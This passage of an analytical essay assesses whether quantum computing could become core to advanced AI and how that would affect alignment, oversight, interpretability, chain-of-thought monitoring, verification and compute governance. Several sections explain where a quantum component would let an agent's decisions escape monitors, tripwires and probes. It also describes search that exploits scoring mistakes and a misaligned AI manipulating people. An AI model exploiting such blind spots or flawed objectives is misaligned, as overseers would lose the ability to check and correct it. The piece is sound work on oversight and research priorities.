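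Quantum data would be scarce, since computing 10,000 energies for a molecule like FeMoco, at 1.1 hours each, would occupy a million-qubit machine for 15 months. The sensible approach is to train a model on plentiful classical data and correct it with a few quantum results. *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) did this for three chemical applications. In *Machine learning quantum data to accelerate quantum Monte Carlo* (2026), researchers trained a model on measurements from Google's Willow chip and calculated one state's energy to within chemical accuracy. The circuit for a second state was too deep for the chip, so they emulated that state's quantum data on a classical computer.

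Classical AI is already good at simulating molecules. In *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential*, Gao, Shayesteh Zadeh and colleagues (2026) simulated whole enzymes in water, with up to 54,000 atoms, for a total of one microsecond. That is four million times as long as the 250 femtoseconds covered by a recent simulation on quantum hardware. In *The convergent laboratory*, Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine AI agents that send only the hardest molecules to a quantum computer, use the results to retrain a machine-learned potential, and have robots test the best candidates. Several of these researchers work for companies that would sell parts of this system. Their most impressive example, a catalyst search that took five weeks instead of an estimated 60, relied on robots, machine learning and human experts.

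Under the removal test, the quantum computer is only a research tool here, as with Spiropulu and Neven's chemistry models. Replacing a model's quantum data with the best classical data would make the model less accurate for some molecules, especially those with several metal atoms, but would hardly affect its ability to write software or plan research. A quantum simulation that leads to a better chip material is also only a research tool, because the chip works without the simulator. Forecasters could usefully estimate how much such a material would add to AI computing power and how many years it would take to reach a factory.

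### Encryption and model weights

Quantum code-breaking affects AI security even if no AI system ever uses a quantum computer. It mainly threatens public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and lets companies sign their software. Companies usually protect stored model weights with symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt the data. Grover's algorithm weakens symmetric encryption, but Sevilla notes that doubling the key length compensates. A thief with an encrypted disk would therefore gain little from a quantum computer, unless the company had used RSA or elliptic curves to protect the disk's key.

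Weights are more exposed in transit, because an eavesdropper could record the encrypted data today as it moves between data centres and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If that happens in 2043, weights recorded in 2026 will be 17 years old and probably worth little. Users' private conversations, or test results that reveal how to make a weapon, could still be sensitive. Researchers can study which AI secrets will stay sensitive that long, and the answer determines what companies should re-encrypt first.

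Forged signatures could do more immediate damage. An attacker with a code-breaking quantum computer could disguise malicious software as a legitimate update and install it on the computers that hold the weights. The attack works only once such a machine exists, but some chips have keys for checking signatures that can't be replaced after manufacture. A chip sold in 2030 might still be running when its key becomes breakable. Forgery is also a risk for any international AI agreement that relies on signed reports from chips.

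In 2019 Sevilla expected that getting people to adopt quantum-resistant encryption would be harder than developing it. Standards now exist, so the remaining job is adoption, which doesn't require specialists in AI alignment. Quantum-resistant encryption also wouldn't stop a thief who has an employee's password. Under the removal test, taking away the attacker's quantum computer would leave every AI system just as capable as before.

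### Quantum processors next to GPUs

In data centres that connect quantum processors to GPUs, the GPUs currently mostly support the quantum processor. They decode its errors, as in Quantinuum's December 2026 demonstration, and in chemistry they also process the samples it produces. Without the quantum processor, language models on the same GPUs would run exactly as before, and the GPUs that had been decoding errors would be free to run more of them.

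The fast connection is for error correction, so it is weak evidence that AI needs quantum computing. Commercial deals are weak evidence too. Stevens reports that Quantinuum has agreements with two cloud providers and that most of its customers are companies in fields such as drugs, energy, chemicals and finance, as one would expect if quantum computers were mainly scientific instruments.

AI agents may well call quantum computers as tools during training and use. In most of these agents, the quantum computer would not meet the test for a core component, but someone should still decide who may see the agents' requests, which requests to refuse and how long to keep the logs.

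### Schiffer's argument about existential risk

Quantum computers could matter a great deal as a research tool without being a core part of advanced AI. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, argues that quantum simulation could make human extinction or a similar catastrophe more likely. The general argument starts from Toby Ord's view that most such risk comes from human technology and is already too high to sustain. Quantum simulation would speed up technology, which would raise the risk unless governance also improved.

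It is doubtful that faster simulation would speed up technological progress much. Schiffer assumes an exponential speedup that would make currently impossible research possible. Sevilla points out that the known speedup is exponential for simulating how a quantum system changes over time, but only polynomial for finding ground states. Faster simulation also helps only if simulation is what slows research down. If difficult electron calculations take up 5% of the time needed to develop a material, doing them instantly saves 5%. Schiffer could reply that simulation would also replace laboratory experiments and so save much more time, but classical simulation already replaces some of them.

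Faster technological progress also doesn't always increase total risk. Suppose humanity faces a dangerous period of 50 years with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, or about 10% overall. If doubling the speed of progress shortens the period to 25 years, the total falls to about 5%, unless the annual risk rises. It might well rise, since laws and treaties take years to negotiate however fast the science moves. The general argument therefore depends on how much quantum simulation would outpace governance, which Schiffer doesn't estimate.

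Schiffer acknowledges that simulation could also reduce risk by helping researchers develop vaccines, cleaner materials and catalysts that remove carbon dioxide, or by replacing experiments on dangerous pathogens, but argues that risks should count for more than benefits because an existential catastrophe is irreversible. This is a good reason to put preventing extinction ahead of cheaper fertiliser. It doesn't justify giving less weight to a vaccine that would have prevented an extinction-level pandemic, because failing to develop that vaccine is just as irreversible. The increase and the reduction in risk have to be compared directly, and nobody has good estimates of either.

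Sevilla looked at particular technologies and found less to worry about. Two biosecurity experts, Jassi Pannu and Gregory Lewis, left Sevilla with the impression that no single bottleneck holds back biological design, so better protein simulation would be a minor improvement. Sevilla guessed that quantum computing would slightly help preparedness. On nanotechnology, Eric Drexler argued that the main problem is designing proteins that fold into a chosen shape, and that classical methods are accurate enough for this. Sevilla was less sure about computer chips. He thought extra computing power might favour AI systems found by brute-force search, which are harder to understand.

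Sevilla spent only about a day on each of these topics, so the conclusions are tentative. Later work on classical computers, such as Gao and colleagues' enzyme simulations, fits them well. Schiffer's broad concern is most plausible for chemistry that classical methods handle badly, a much smaller area than technology as a whole.

Schiffer also describes a misaligned AI that uses quantum simulation as a tool. A quantum computer in the cloud would let the AI do much of its research itself, instead of paying or manipulating people to do the laboratory work. The AI could be wholly classical, but it would still have to make whatever it had designed. Robotic laboratories could remove that obstacle sooner than quantum computers could, since Huerta and colleagues describe one that Carnegie Mellon University is already building to turn written instructions into experiments.

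Large quantum computers will probably be few, expensive and easy to locate, so operators could feasibly screen their users. It would be harder to tell from a simulation request whether a molecule is meant as a medicine or a poison. Checks on robotic laboratories and chemical suppliers would also cover designs from classical computers, so those checks probably deserve attention first.

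## Working out which alignment methods a quantum component would affect

If quantum computing became core to advanced AI, most alignment methods could still be used, because they work on a system's behaviour or on its classical parts. Only methods that read a system's internal state while it runs would be at risk. Few alignment researchers relied on such methods in 2019, but many do now.

### Sevilla and Moreno's argument

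Sevilla and Moreno reduced quantum computing to three rules of thumb:

1. Quantum speedup: a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually only quadratically faster.
2. Quantum obfuscation: nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it runs.
3. Quantum isolation: a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without part of its state becoming classical.

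Sevilla and Moreno concluded from the speedup rule that alignment researchers can treat a quantum computer as a black box that makes programs faster. Research on a problem usually moves from a precise statement of the problem to a solution in theory, then an inefficient program and finally a practical one. Quantum algorithms have mostly helped with the later stages, by speeding up solutions to problems already stated precisely. Sevilla and Moreno thought alignment was still stuck on stating the problem, so they expected quantum computing to contribute little. They likewise expected no new insights for AI capabilities, but they did expect a compute overhang, in which known algorithms that require too much computation suddenly become practical.

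They divided alignment work into incentive design, which builds a system to pursue the intended goals, and active oversight, which monitors a system and intervenes if it appears unsafe. In their view, incentive design doesn't depend on whether the hardware is quantum, just as it doesn't depend on whether an agent runs on graphics chips. A classical agent could do anything a quantum agent can, given exponentially more time, and a design isn't really safe if it relies on the agent being short of computing power.

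This would be convincing if the evidence for safety were a mathematical proof about the agent's goals, but developers have no such proofs. They train a model, test it and fix the faults they find, which shows only that it behaves well with about as much computing power as it had in the tests. Suppose a program searches for the plan with the highest score, and one plan in a billion scores highly by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. A classical search through a million plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A quantum search with a quadratic speedup covers a trillion plans in about the same number of steps, and about 1,000 of those exploit the mistake. The quantum search is therefore very likely to choose a plan that exploits the mistake, even though its objective is the same.

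### Four possible exceptions

Sevilla and Moreno did expect quantum obfuscation to interfere with some active oversight, and they discussed four areas where quantum computing might matter.

A tripwire raises an alarm, or blocks an agent, when the agent tries to tamper with its own reward. A quantum component could stop a tripwire from working if the tripwire has to read the agent's internal state. Overseers would also be unable to treat unreadable computation as a warning sign, as they can in an ordinary program, because it is normal in a quantum computer.

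Sevilla and Moreno sketched a replacement that runs inside the quantum computer. The program flips an extra qubit in any branch of the superposition where something forbidden happens, and the overseer checks that qubit. If the forbidden branches have a total probability of one in a million, detecting them takes about a million runs with simple measurements, or roughly 1,000 with a relative of Grover's algorithm. Measuring the qubit barely disturbs the state when the result is almost certain, as it is here. After a result of "nothing forbidden", the squared overlap with the original state is 99.9999%. Defining "forbidden" precisely enough for a program to apply is the hard part, and it is just as hard on a classical computer.

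Adversarial blinding keeps an agent from learning certain facts, such as how the overseer calculates its reward. An overseer with a quantum computer could base the reward on a probability distribution that no classical agent can calculate. Informed oversight means checking an agent's behaviour using much less computing power than the agent has, and a quantum computer might speed up the checks. Both proposals assume that the overseer has a quantum computer and the agent doesn't, so they offer little help with an AI that has a quantum core.

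The last area is side effects, meaning unwanted interactions with the outside world. Sevilla and Moreno explain why the isolation rule doesn't make a quantum AI easy to contain, even though any contact with the world leaves a mark on its state. Part of the state may be classical for harmless reasons, and an overseer who measures it to check makes it classical anyway. A program that can tolerate losing some of its superposition can also interact with the world freely.

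So a quantum core would clearly damage an existing method in only one of these four areas, tripwires, and only if the tripwire depends on internal states.

### How much of a quantum state an overseer can read

Reading out a full 50-qubit state is infeasible. The state has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, amplitudes, and estimating them all takes at least about that many runs. At a tenth of a second per run, the shortest time Bennink and colleagues expect for a useful subroutine, this would take more than three million years.

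Interpretability researchers look for particular patterns in a language model rather than reading all of its numbers, and an overseer can look for patterns in a quantum state too. Someone who has the program and its inputs can also get a fresh copy of the state by running the program again and stopping at the same point, which the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent.

Rerunning the program doesn't always work. If its course depends on random measurement results, a rerun may take a different path, and with 20 such random bits only about one rerun in a million repeats the original. Quantum oracle sketching discards its data as it goes, so it couldn't be rerun unless somebody stored the data, which would eliminate the method's memory saving.

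Each fresh copy allows only one full measurement, so the number of copies matters. Huang, Kueng and Preskill (2020), in *Predicting Many Properties of a Quantum System from Very Few Measurements*, showed how to learn a lot from a few. The experimenter applies a random operation to each copy, measures all the qubits and stores the result along with a note of the operation. A classical computer can later use this collection, called a classical shadow, to estimate many properties of the state, including ones that nobody had thought of when the measurements took place. The number of copies needed is roughly

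N ≈ log(M) × s / ε²

where M is the number of properties, ε is the acceptable error and s depends on the kind of property. In the simplest version, the experimenter measures each qubit separately in a random direction. For a correlation between k qubits, s is then about 3^k, however many qubits the machine has.

A 50-qubit state has about 11,000 two-qubit correlations, nine for each of its 1,225 pairs. Estimating all of them to within 0.1 takes about 8,400 copies of the state, ignoring constants, or 14 minutes if each copy takes a tenth of a second. Estimating a correlation between all 50 qubits the same way would take more than 10²⁵ copies. Huang, Kueng and Preskill proved that, in general, no method that measures one copy at a time can do much better. But someone who knew in advance which 50-qubit correlation to look for could measure it directly with about 100 copies.

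An overseer can therefore learn a lot about small groups of qubits, but has to know what to look for when the information is spread across many. *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) applies machine learning to classical shadows, and this approach might eventually help overseers find out what to look for.

If the quantum part is a subroutine, its inputs and outputs are ordinary data that anyone with access can read. The machines that Bennink and colleagues describe would return at most 10,000 bits a second, or 108 megabytes a day, so an overseer could easily store all their answers.

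### Verifying a quantum computation with a classical computer

An overseer who has the logs still needs to know whether the answers are right. Some are easy to check, such as the factors of a number, but for others a classical computer can't repeat the calculation. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a classical computer could nevertheless check any quantum computation by exchanging messages with the quantum machine. Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, proved that it can, given an assumption about cryptography. For a yes-or-no question, the protocol works as follows:

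1. The classical verifier translates the question into a description of a physical system that has a low-energy state only if the answer is yes. An honest quantum computer prepares that state. To estimate its energy, the verifier needs measurements of the qubits, each in one of two ways.
2. For each qubit, the verifier sends the quantum computer a mathematical function and keeps a secret key that reverses it. If the verifier wants one kind of measurement, every output of the function comes from two different inputs. If it wants the other kind, every output comes from only one. The quantum computer can't tell which type of function it has received.
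3. The quantum computer applies the function to a superposition of inputs, measures the output and sends the result back. This commits it to a particular state. When two inputs match the output, the verifier can find both with the key, but the quantum computer can't.
4. The verifier randomly chooses between two requests. It either asks for an input that matches the output, which it can check, or asks for the measurement that reveals the energy, which it decodes with the key.

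The quantum computer has to send a commitment before it receives the verifier's request, so it can't tailor a false answer to each possible request. A cheating machine can still pass a single run with a probability of up to three quarters, according to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019). The verifier therefore repeats the protocol, and the chance of such a machine passing all of 50 independent runs is less than one in a million.

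Mahadev's proof assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve learning with errors, the lattice problem of recovering hidden numbers from slightly inaccurate equations. Anthropic's quantum attack, published in November 2026, works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which the basic version of learning with errors lacks. CIRG considers other results from the same release meaningful evidence that mainstream encryption based on unstructured lattices is secure, so the assumption looks slightly safer than before.

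The main obstacle is the computing resources required. Holler and Natarajan (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games*, calculate that the resources for Mahadev's protocol grow with the cube of the number of operations, so checking a program with a million operations would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. The resources for their own protocol grow almost in proportion to the number of operations, although the encryption multiplies the total by a further factor, and the number of messages grows with the length of the program. Mahadev's protocol needs only four messages, but they get longer as the computation does. *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022) shows how to keep the messages short.

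Experiments are at a very early stage. In *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation*, Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues (2022) used eight trapped-ion qubits to verify a calculation on a single qubit. They had to replace the secure functions with tiny fixed ones because the full protocol was far too demanding for the hardware. They also found that verification requires much more accurate operations than the calculation alone.

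Even a perfect verification protocol would show only that a computation was correct, not that it was safe. It could confirm that a plan scores highest under a given objective, but not that the objective is good or that the plan would harm nobody. Verification protects against faulty hardware and cloud operators who run the wrong program. To verify safety itself, somebody would first have to express it as a precise yes-or-no question, and Sevilla and Moreno thought alignment was stuck on that step.

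### Research on interpreting quantum models

A small field already studies how to explain the outputs of quantum machine learning models. *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues, 2024) describes why tools for classical networks don't simply carry over. Many rely on the fast backward pass, which quantum computers lack, and circuits restricted enough to avoid such problems may be easy to simulate classically. The paper proposes two explanation methods for trainable circuits. It also points out that quantum models have no practical use yet, so researchers could still design them to be explainable from the start.

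So far, most tools for explaining quantum models are adapted from classical ones. *IQNN-CS* (2025), which presents an interpretable quantum model for credit scoring, reviews several that estimate how much each input feature affected a prediction. *Component Based Quantum Machine Learning Explainability* (2025) still describes this work as underdeveloped, and proposes explaining a quantum algorithm one component at a time.

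*Entanglement as Memory* (Roll, 2026) examined how tiny quantum language models store information. The models had to remember whether a sequence began with A or B while reading up to 20 irrelevant symbols. A successful one-qubit model stored the answer as a direction, up or down, that the later symbols didn't reverse. A classical model built from ordinary three-dimensional rotations behaved identically. Two-qubit models with an entangling operation stored information about the answer in the entanglement between the qubits. Removing that operation after training cut their accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models.

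Entanglement didn't improve the models, however. Two-qubit models trained without it scored 100% in simulation, compared with 96% for those with it. Roll reports that the entanglement strategy failed on IBM's hardware because of noise. But the two-qubit models scored about 40% there, worse than guessing, with or without the entangling operation, so entanglement may not have caused the failure. The study shows that researchers can work out how a trained quantum model works. This was possible because two qubits have only four amplitudes, so the study gives little reason to expect the same success with 50 qubits.

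In *Inherent interpretability provides inherent value in quantum machine learning*, Gili and Bradshaw (2026) favour building models whose structure guarantees some of their behaviour. For example, if rotating an image shouldn't change its label, designers can choose a circuit that respects that symmetry, so nobody has to read the quantum state to confirm it. This looks more promising for large circuits than inspecting them afterwards. But guarantees about symmetry are much simpler than guarantees about goals, which quantum researchers rarely discuss. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) is one of the few papers to mention alignment, in an overview of safety methods that might transfer from classical to quantum models.

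### Quantum agents and classical agents that call quantum computers

Obfuscation would matter most for a true quantum agent, one that kept its goals, memory and plans in a quantum state. A classical agent that calls quantum subroutines would usually hide much less.

A quantum agent could keep very little information in its qubits, because nobody can retrieve more than n bits from n qubits. The US Department of Energy's range for later machines tops out at 10,000 logical qubits, which could hold at most 1,250 retrievable bytes, less than a page of text. An agent that works on a project for days has to remember far more, so its long-term memory would have to be classical. Its emails, commands and purchases would be classical too. In current designs for trainable quantum circuits, the learned settings are also ordinary numbers that anyone with access can read, and only the intermediate states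 are hidden.

If quantum computing does become a core part of advanced AI, there seems to be about a 95% chance that the AI will be a classical agent that sends some problems to a quantum computer. If a quantum computer did part of the training instead, the finished model could still be an ordinary network that researchers could probe as they do today.

When a classical agent uses a quantum subroutine, the risk depends on how much of the agent's decision-making happens inside the subroutine. Calculating the energy of a molecule involves none, but a subroutine that chooses between long-term plans could make many of the agent's most important decisions where overseers can't observe them, even if it returned only a few bits.

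### What alignment researchers work on now

Sevilla and Moreno expected little disruption from quantum computing, partly because most alignment work in 2019 was incentive design. They had reviewed the research agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agendas and the iterated distillation and amplification proposal. Incentive design no longer represents the field well. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists about 200 outputs on interpretability, more than 180 on evaluations, and 45 on monitoring, safeguards and the control of possibly misaligned models.

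Counting people gives a different impression, because the review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on improving models' behaviour through training but lists only 18 outputs for them. Its numbers are rough, since the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic. Training also matches incentive design only loosely, because Sevilla and Moreno use that term for designs that someone has verified to be safe.

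Companies now combine the two approaches. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to oversee models during training and then monitor them in case the training has failed. Obfuscation therefore threatens a larger part of alignment research than it did in 2019, but only where overseers need access to a model's internal states. Much of today's monitoring relies on what a model writes and does. The effects differ a good deal between research programmes.

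A quantum component could hinder interpretability more than any other alignment method. Researchers record a network's internal numbers for many inputs, then train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether it is representing a concept such as deception. They can also change those numbers to steer its behaviour. Arb Research's review describes one research programme motivated by the worry that probes and steering depend on AI continuing to run as linear algebra on GPUs. Inside a quantum component, a classical shadow like the one above takes 14 minutes per input, so recording 10,000 inputs would take one machine 97 days and reveal only properties of small groups of qubits. The surrounding classical network would stay as readable as it is now, including its representation of the problem it sends to the quantum component and the answer it gets back. Interpretability might become easier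 if a short quantum search, with an objective that people can read, replaced a large network that nobody understood.

Monitoring written reasoning would mostly still work with a quantum component. Current reasoning models write out steps in ordinary language before they answer, and a monitor reads these for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and OpenAI already uses it on frontier models and internal agents. Even without a quantum computer, the written steps don't always reflect the model's real computation, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers' choices could make them less informative.

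A quantum subroutine would further weaken monitoring of an agent's written reasoning, because it produces no written record of its intermediate steps. If an agent has a subroutine pick one of ten plans instead of comparing them in writing, the monitor can no longer read the comparison. It can still read why the agent made the call, what problem it sent and how it used the answer. Quantum calls would also be slow and expensive, so agents would make few of them, and developers could require a written justification for each.

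*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving an AI accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. In debate, one proposed solution, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a less capable judge. One debater can expose a false calculation by pointing to the step where it went wrong. A quantum computation leaves no record of its steps, and working out the amplitudes at a given step is probably too hard even for a quantum computer, so the debaters may be unable to identify a faulty step. For yes-or-no results, Mahadev's protocol, or a more efficient successor, could let a debater prove to a classical judge that a quantum computation gave the claimed answer. Overseers with their own quantum computer could instead rerun the computation.

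Training a model to behave well relies on its outputs, so it doesn't require access to internal states, but it does require a great many attempts. If each attempt included a two-hour quantum calculation, a million attempts would take 228 years of machine time, so developers would probably train the agent with a fast classical stand-in and connect the quantum component later. The deployed system would then search more powerfully than the one they trained, which is when mistakes in the objective that had seemed harmless start to matter. A quantum component seems unlikely to make any part of this training easier.

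Evaluations test behaviour from the outside, so they would still work, but more slowly. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, evaluators need about 30,000 runs, which would take nearly seven years of machine time at two hours per run. Developers can replay a classical model's run exactly by reusing the same random numbers. They couldn't do this with a quantum component, because quantum measurements give new random results every time. But evaluators could disconnect the quantum component and see directly which dangerous capabilities depend on it.

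Governance of computing hardware would probably benefit most from a quantum component. Quantum computers are large and few, so they would be much easier to track than AI chips, which are small and number in the millions. Holler and Natarajan describe a centralised "quantum cloud" as the dominant way to provide access. A register of the machines, their owners and their heaviest users might be enough to identify every AI developer that relies on one. If an AI system had a core quantum component, operators could also remove most of its transformative capability by cutting its connection to the quantum computer. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) already calls for regulated access and human review, because AI agents that run quantum experiments reduce the expertise people need to operate the hardware.

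Some existing rules would work less well for AI with a quantum component. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and such a threshold would miss most of what the quantum component contributed. Quantum computers would also be harder to track if they became common, and they would have to become common if an AI service needed tens of thousands of them. While they remained rare, the few companies and governments that owned them would have a great deal of power over advanced AI. Sevilla and Moreno raised this concentration as an open question, and their argument about incentive design doesn't settle it.

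### Whether machine learning itself would change

A reader of the 2019 paper objected to its whole approach, arguing that oversight that reads a computer's state isn't very important and that the real task is to predict how machine learning would change once quantum computers were available. The reader guessed that the main application would be using quantum annealing to find good solutions to optimisation problems of a few hundred to a few thousand bits.

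Sevilla agreed that reading the state mattered less than understanding how a program would behave and shaping its incentives. But he saw annealing as essentially an extension of Grover's algorithm, and doubted that speedups would be better than quadratic except on very contrived problems. He expected that faster computing would mostly affect when advanced AI arrives and would not violate the assumptions behind alignment research.

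Quantum speedups are very uneven. They do little for the matrix multiplication in today's networks and much more for some kinds of search, sampling and simulation. Sevilla's reply would be right about a uniform speedup, because if every program ran ten times faster, developers would train larger versions of the same models sooner. But if AI systems came to depend on a quantum component, their developers would presumably have redesigned them around the tasks it did well. Researchers have since estimated fourth-power and sixth-power speedups for certain optimisation and sampling problems, so a quadratic limit now looks too pessimistic for those.

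A quantum component would most likely make an AI system rely more on explicit search for high-scoring answers and less on a network's learned judgement. Overseers could then read the objective as a formula, which they can't do with goals that a network has learned. But the formula would have to be much closer to correct, because a stronger search is more likely to find answers that score well only because of errors in the formula. Researchers can study this problem without a quantum computer by giving a classical search program a flawed objective, increasing the number of candidates it examines, and measuring how quickly answers that exploit the flaw come to dominate the results.

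## Deciding how much research effort the question deserves

On plausible assumptions, the chance that all three conditions hold is between about 0.1% and 1.5%. That is too low to justify a full research programme now, but a short study and a few days of monitoring each year are probably worth the effort.

### The combined estimate

The table multiplies the three conditional probabilities for each AI timeline.

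| AI timeline | Hardware first | Core, given hardware first | Priorities change, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18% | 3% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Long | 50% | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |

The hardware figures are the survey-based ones for a code-breaking machine, and the other inputs are judgements not directly based on data. The estimated chance of a quantum core is higher on the long timeline because engineers have more time to find uses for quantum computers.

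The chance of a quantum core affects the result most. It is 3.3 times as high in the bottom row as in the top one, compared with 2.8 times for hardware and 1.5 times for priorities. It also has the least evidence behind it. Someone who put this chance at 20% instead of 10% on the long timeline would get 3% overall.

Putting 70% on the short timeline and 30% on the long one gives 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1.5%, or about 0.5%. Averaging each column first and then multiplying the averages gives only 0.3%, because it ignores that the three inputs rise together. About 85% of the 0.5% comes from the long timeline, so if quantum computing does turn out to matter for alignment, researchers will probably still have many years to prepare.

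### What the probability leaves out

A 0.5% chance can still justify research if early work is valuable enough and nobody else is doing it. The strongest argument for starting early is that theory can take a long time. Mahadev's answer to Gottesman's question about verification, for example, came 14 years later. If overseers will need a result like that, they can't count on getting it within a year. AI may shorten such delays, since it is already proving theorems about quantum algorithms.

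By one crude measure, the subject gets roughly the attention it deserves. *Can quantum computation be used to mitigate existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 10 forum posts tagged "quantum computing" and 2,431 tagged "AI safety". The first number is about 0.4% of the second, close to the combined probability of 0.5%. To make a similar estimate for people, suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and a quantum core would change a tenth of what they do. Dividing effort in proportion to probability would then give the subject 1,000 × 0.5% × 10%, or half a person.

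A new quantum programme would compete for money and people with good proposals that already lack funding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund for alignment research, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One of the funded projects is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily, which would be useful whatever hardware AI runs on. Grants go up to £1 million, and according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute didn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

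Most alignment work on quantum computing can wait. Smaller machines would probably exist for years before a quantum computer mattered to AI, and by then researchers would know what AI used it for. Waiting is riskier if a government builds such a computer in secret, or if someone finds an algorithm that suddenly makes a small machine useful. AI-assisted discovery makes finding such an algorithm more likely than it was in 2019.

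### What researchers have recommended

After about 80 hours of work on a report for philanthropists, Sevilla recommended funding roughly 100 more hours to study when quantum computers will arrive, and whether and how governments could regulate them. The answers would show whether further research was worthwhile. Sevilla weakly opposed grants for research on specific applications, because some of it depended on other unanswered questions, some concerned uses where quantum computing didn't seem very relevant, and some already had enough support from governments, companies or universities. Sevilla also advised against choosing a career in quantum computing for philanthropic reasons, since the field already had enough talent to do the exploratory work.

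This advice is still good. Sevilla and Riedel produced a forecast the following year, and others have since made better ones, so the timelines half of the 100 hours of work only needs updating. Regulation has had less attention. The claim about existing support is easier to dispute. In *Quantum Open Source with Will Zeng and Ziyaad Bhorat*, an episode of the podcast The New Quantum Era, the guests argue that philanthropists should fund open-source quantum software because it is too applied for academic grants and too much of a public good for venture capital. That may be right, but better quantum software would mostly make quantum computers useful sooner, which isn't a reason to fund alignment research on them.

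Schiffer wants research on assessing and controlling the risks of quantum computing to expand and to start early, because of Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controls, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology may have spread too widely to control. The dilemma applies less strongly to quantum computers than to software. Large machines will probably be few and easy to find for some years, so governments could still set rules for access after the first useful ones exist. Schiffer's worry is that quantum simulation could speed up dangerous technology. That is a reason to study who may use the machines and for what, but it is little help in working out how to align an AI that contains one.

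Moreno, who wrote the 2019 paper with Sevilla, faced the career question personally and discussed it in *A tough career decision* (2022). Moreno was finishing a doctorate in quantum algorithms and had won a grant to work on AI safety. Some people argued that the AI safety community would benefit from a quantum expert, but Moreno was unconvinced. Quantum computing seemed very unlikely to affect AI safety, and a quantum specialist could learn the connection fairly quickly if it became important, though Moreno conceded that very few other people were in a position to do so. The grant proposal was about causality in language models, so even one of the few people qualified to study quantum alignment preferred a different alignment problem. Moreno reluctantly leaned towards a job at a quantum computing company, largely for personal reasons.

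Moreno, posting as PabloAMC, estimated in a later forum comment that error correction and other hardware requirements slow a quantum computer by about ten orders of magnitude. Hoefler and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since an A100 chip does about 20 billion times as many multiplications a second as the quantum computer they optimistically assume.

On the forum, Flodorner argued that quantum expertise could help people choose between research agendas. For instance, a funder who expected quantum computing to be a core part of advanced AI might move money from interpretability to tracking AI hardware. This is a good reason to answer the question once and publish the answer for every funder and researcher to use, but a weaker reason to make a career of studying it, because the answer changes slowly.

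### Research and funding in 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects combine the words "quantum", "AI" and "safety", but few concern alignment. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* distinguishes reliable AI, which performs as intended without unexpected failures, from robust AI, which tolerates disturbances in its data, and from alignment, which means specifying a training objective that produces what the developer wants. A quantum model could be reliable and still optimize for a bad objective.

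By that standard, *Q-SafeML* (2025) is real research on reliability. It adapts a method that compares the data a model receives in use with the expected data, and warns when predictions may be wrong. It describes safety as underexplored in quantum machine learning. *Quantum AGI* (2025) is closer to alignment. It examines, for example, what it would mean for a quantum agent to keep the same identity over time when nobody can copy its state. The paper is purely theoretical, and acknowledges that any practical consequences depend on how engineers build such a system and correct its errors.

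No public programme appears to fund alignment research for AI systems that have a quantum core, though some fund related problems. Google Research's *Quantum computing security* invited proposals in 2026 on threats to quantum computers shared by several customers, where one customer's program can disturb another's or leak its data. This work would help protect an AI system that used such a machine. *Integration of AI/HPC with quantum computing*, a call from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, pays for connecting quantum computers to conventional computing systems, which advances capability rather than safety.

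The fullest recent advice to funders is in *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence*, which about 40 researchers revised in December 2026. Its safety recommendations concern AI agents that operate quantum hardware, and the urgent need to replace breakable encryption. It also gives funders a way to tell research from marketing, which is to ask for the total number of runs:

total runs = runs per quantity × quantities per training step × training steps

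For example, measuring each quantity to within 1% takes about 10,000 runs. With 1,000 quantities per step and 1,000 steps, training takes 10 billion runs, or 116 days at 1,000 runs a second. Most published results on quantum machine learning omit this total. A claim of quantum advantage provides little evidence if it also leaves out data loading, readout or a comparison with a well-tuned classical method.

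Company statements can be informative when they run against the company's interest. Spiropulu and Neven predict that advanced AI will use quantum computation, but they write that AI and quantum computing "remain largely distinct technologies" today.

### A small study, a full programme or watching for signs

A rough calculation can compare the options, using a year of ordinary alignment research by one person as the unit. All the inputs are assumptions:

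- A full programme employs ten people for five years, so it uses 50 researcher-years. If all three conditions hold, it is worth 2,000 researcher-years, or 40 times what it uses. Otherwise it is worth nothing.
- Watching for signs takes 40 hours a year for ten years, or 0.2 researcher-years in total. It gives a timely warning in 80% of the cases where the programme is needed, and a programme that starts after the warning keeps three-quarters of its value. There is also a 3% chance of a false alarm that starts the programme for nothing.
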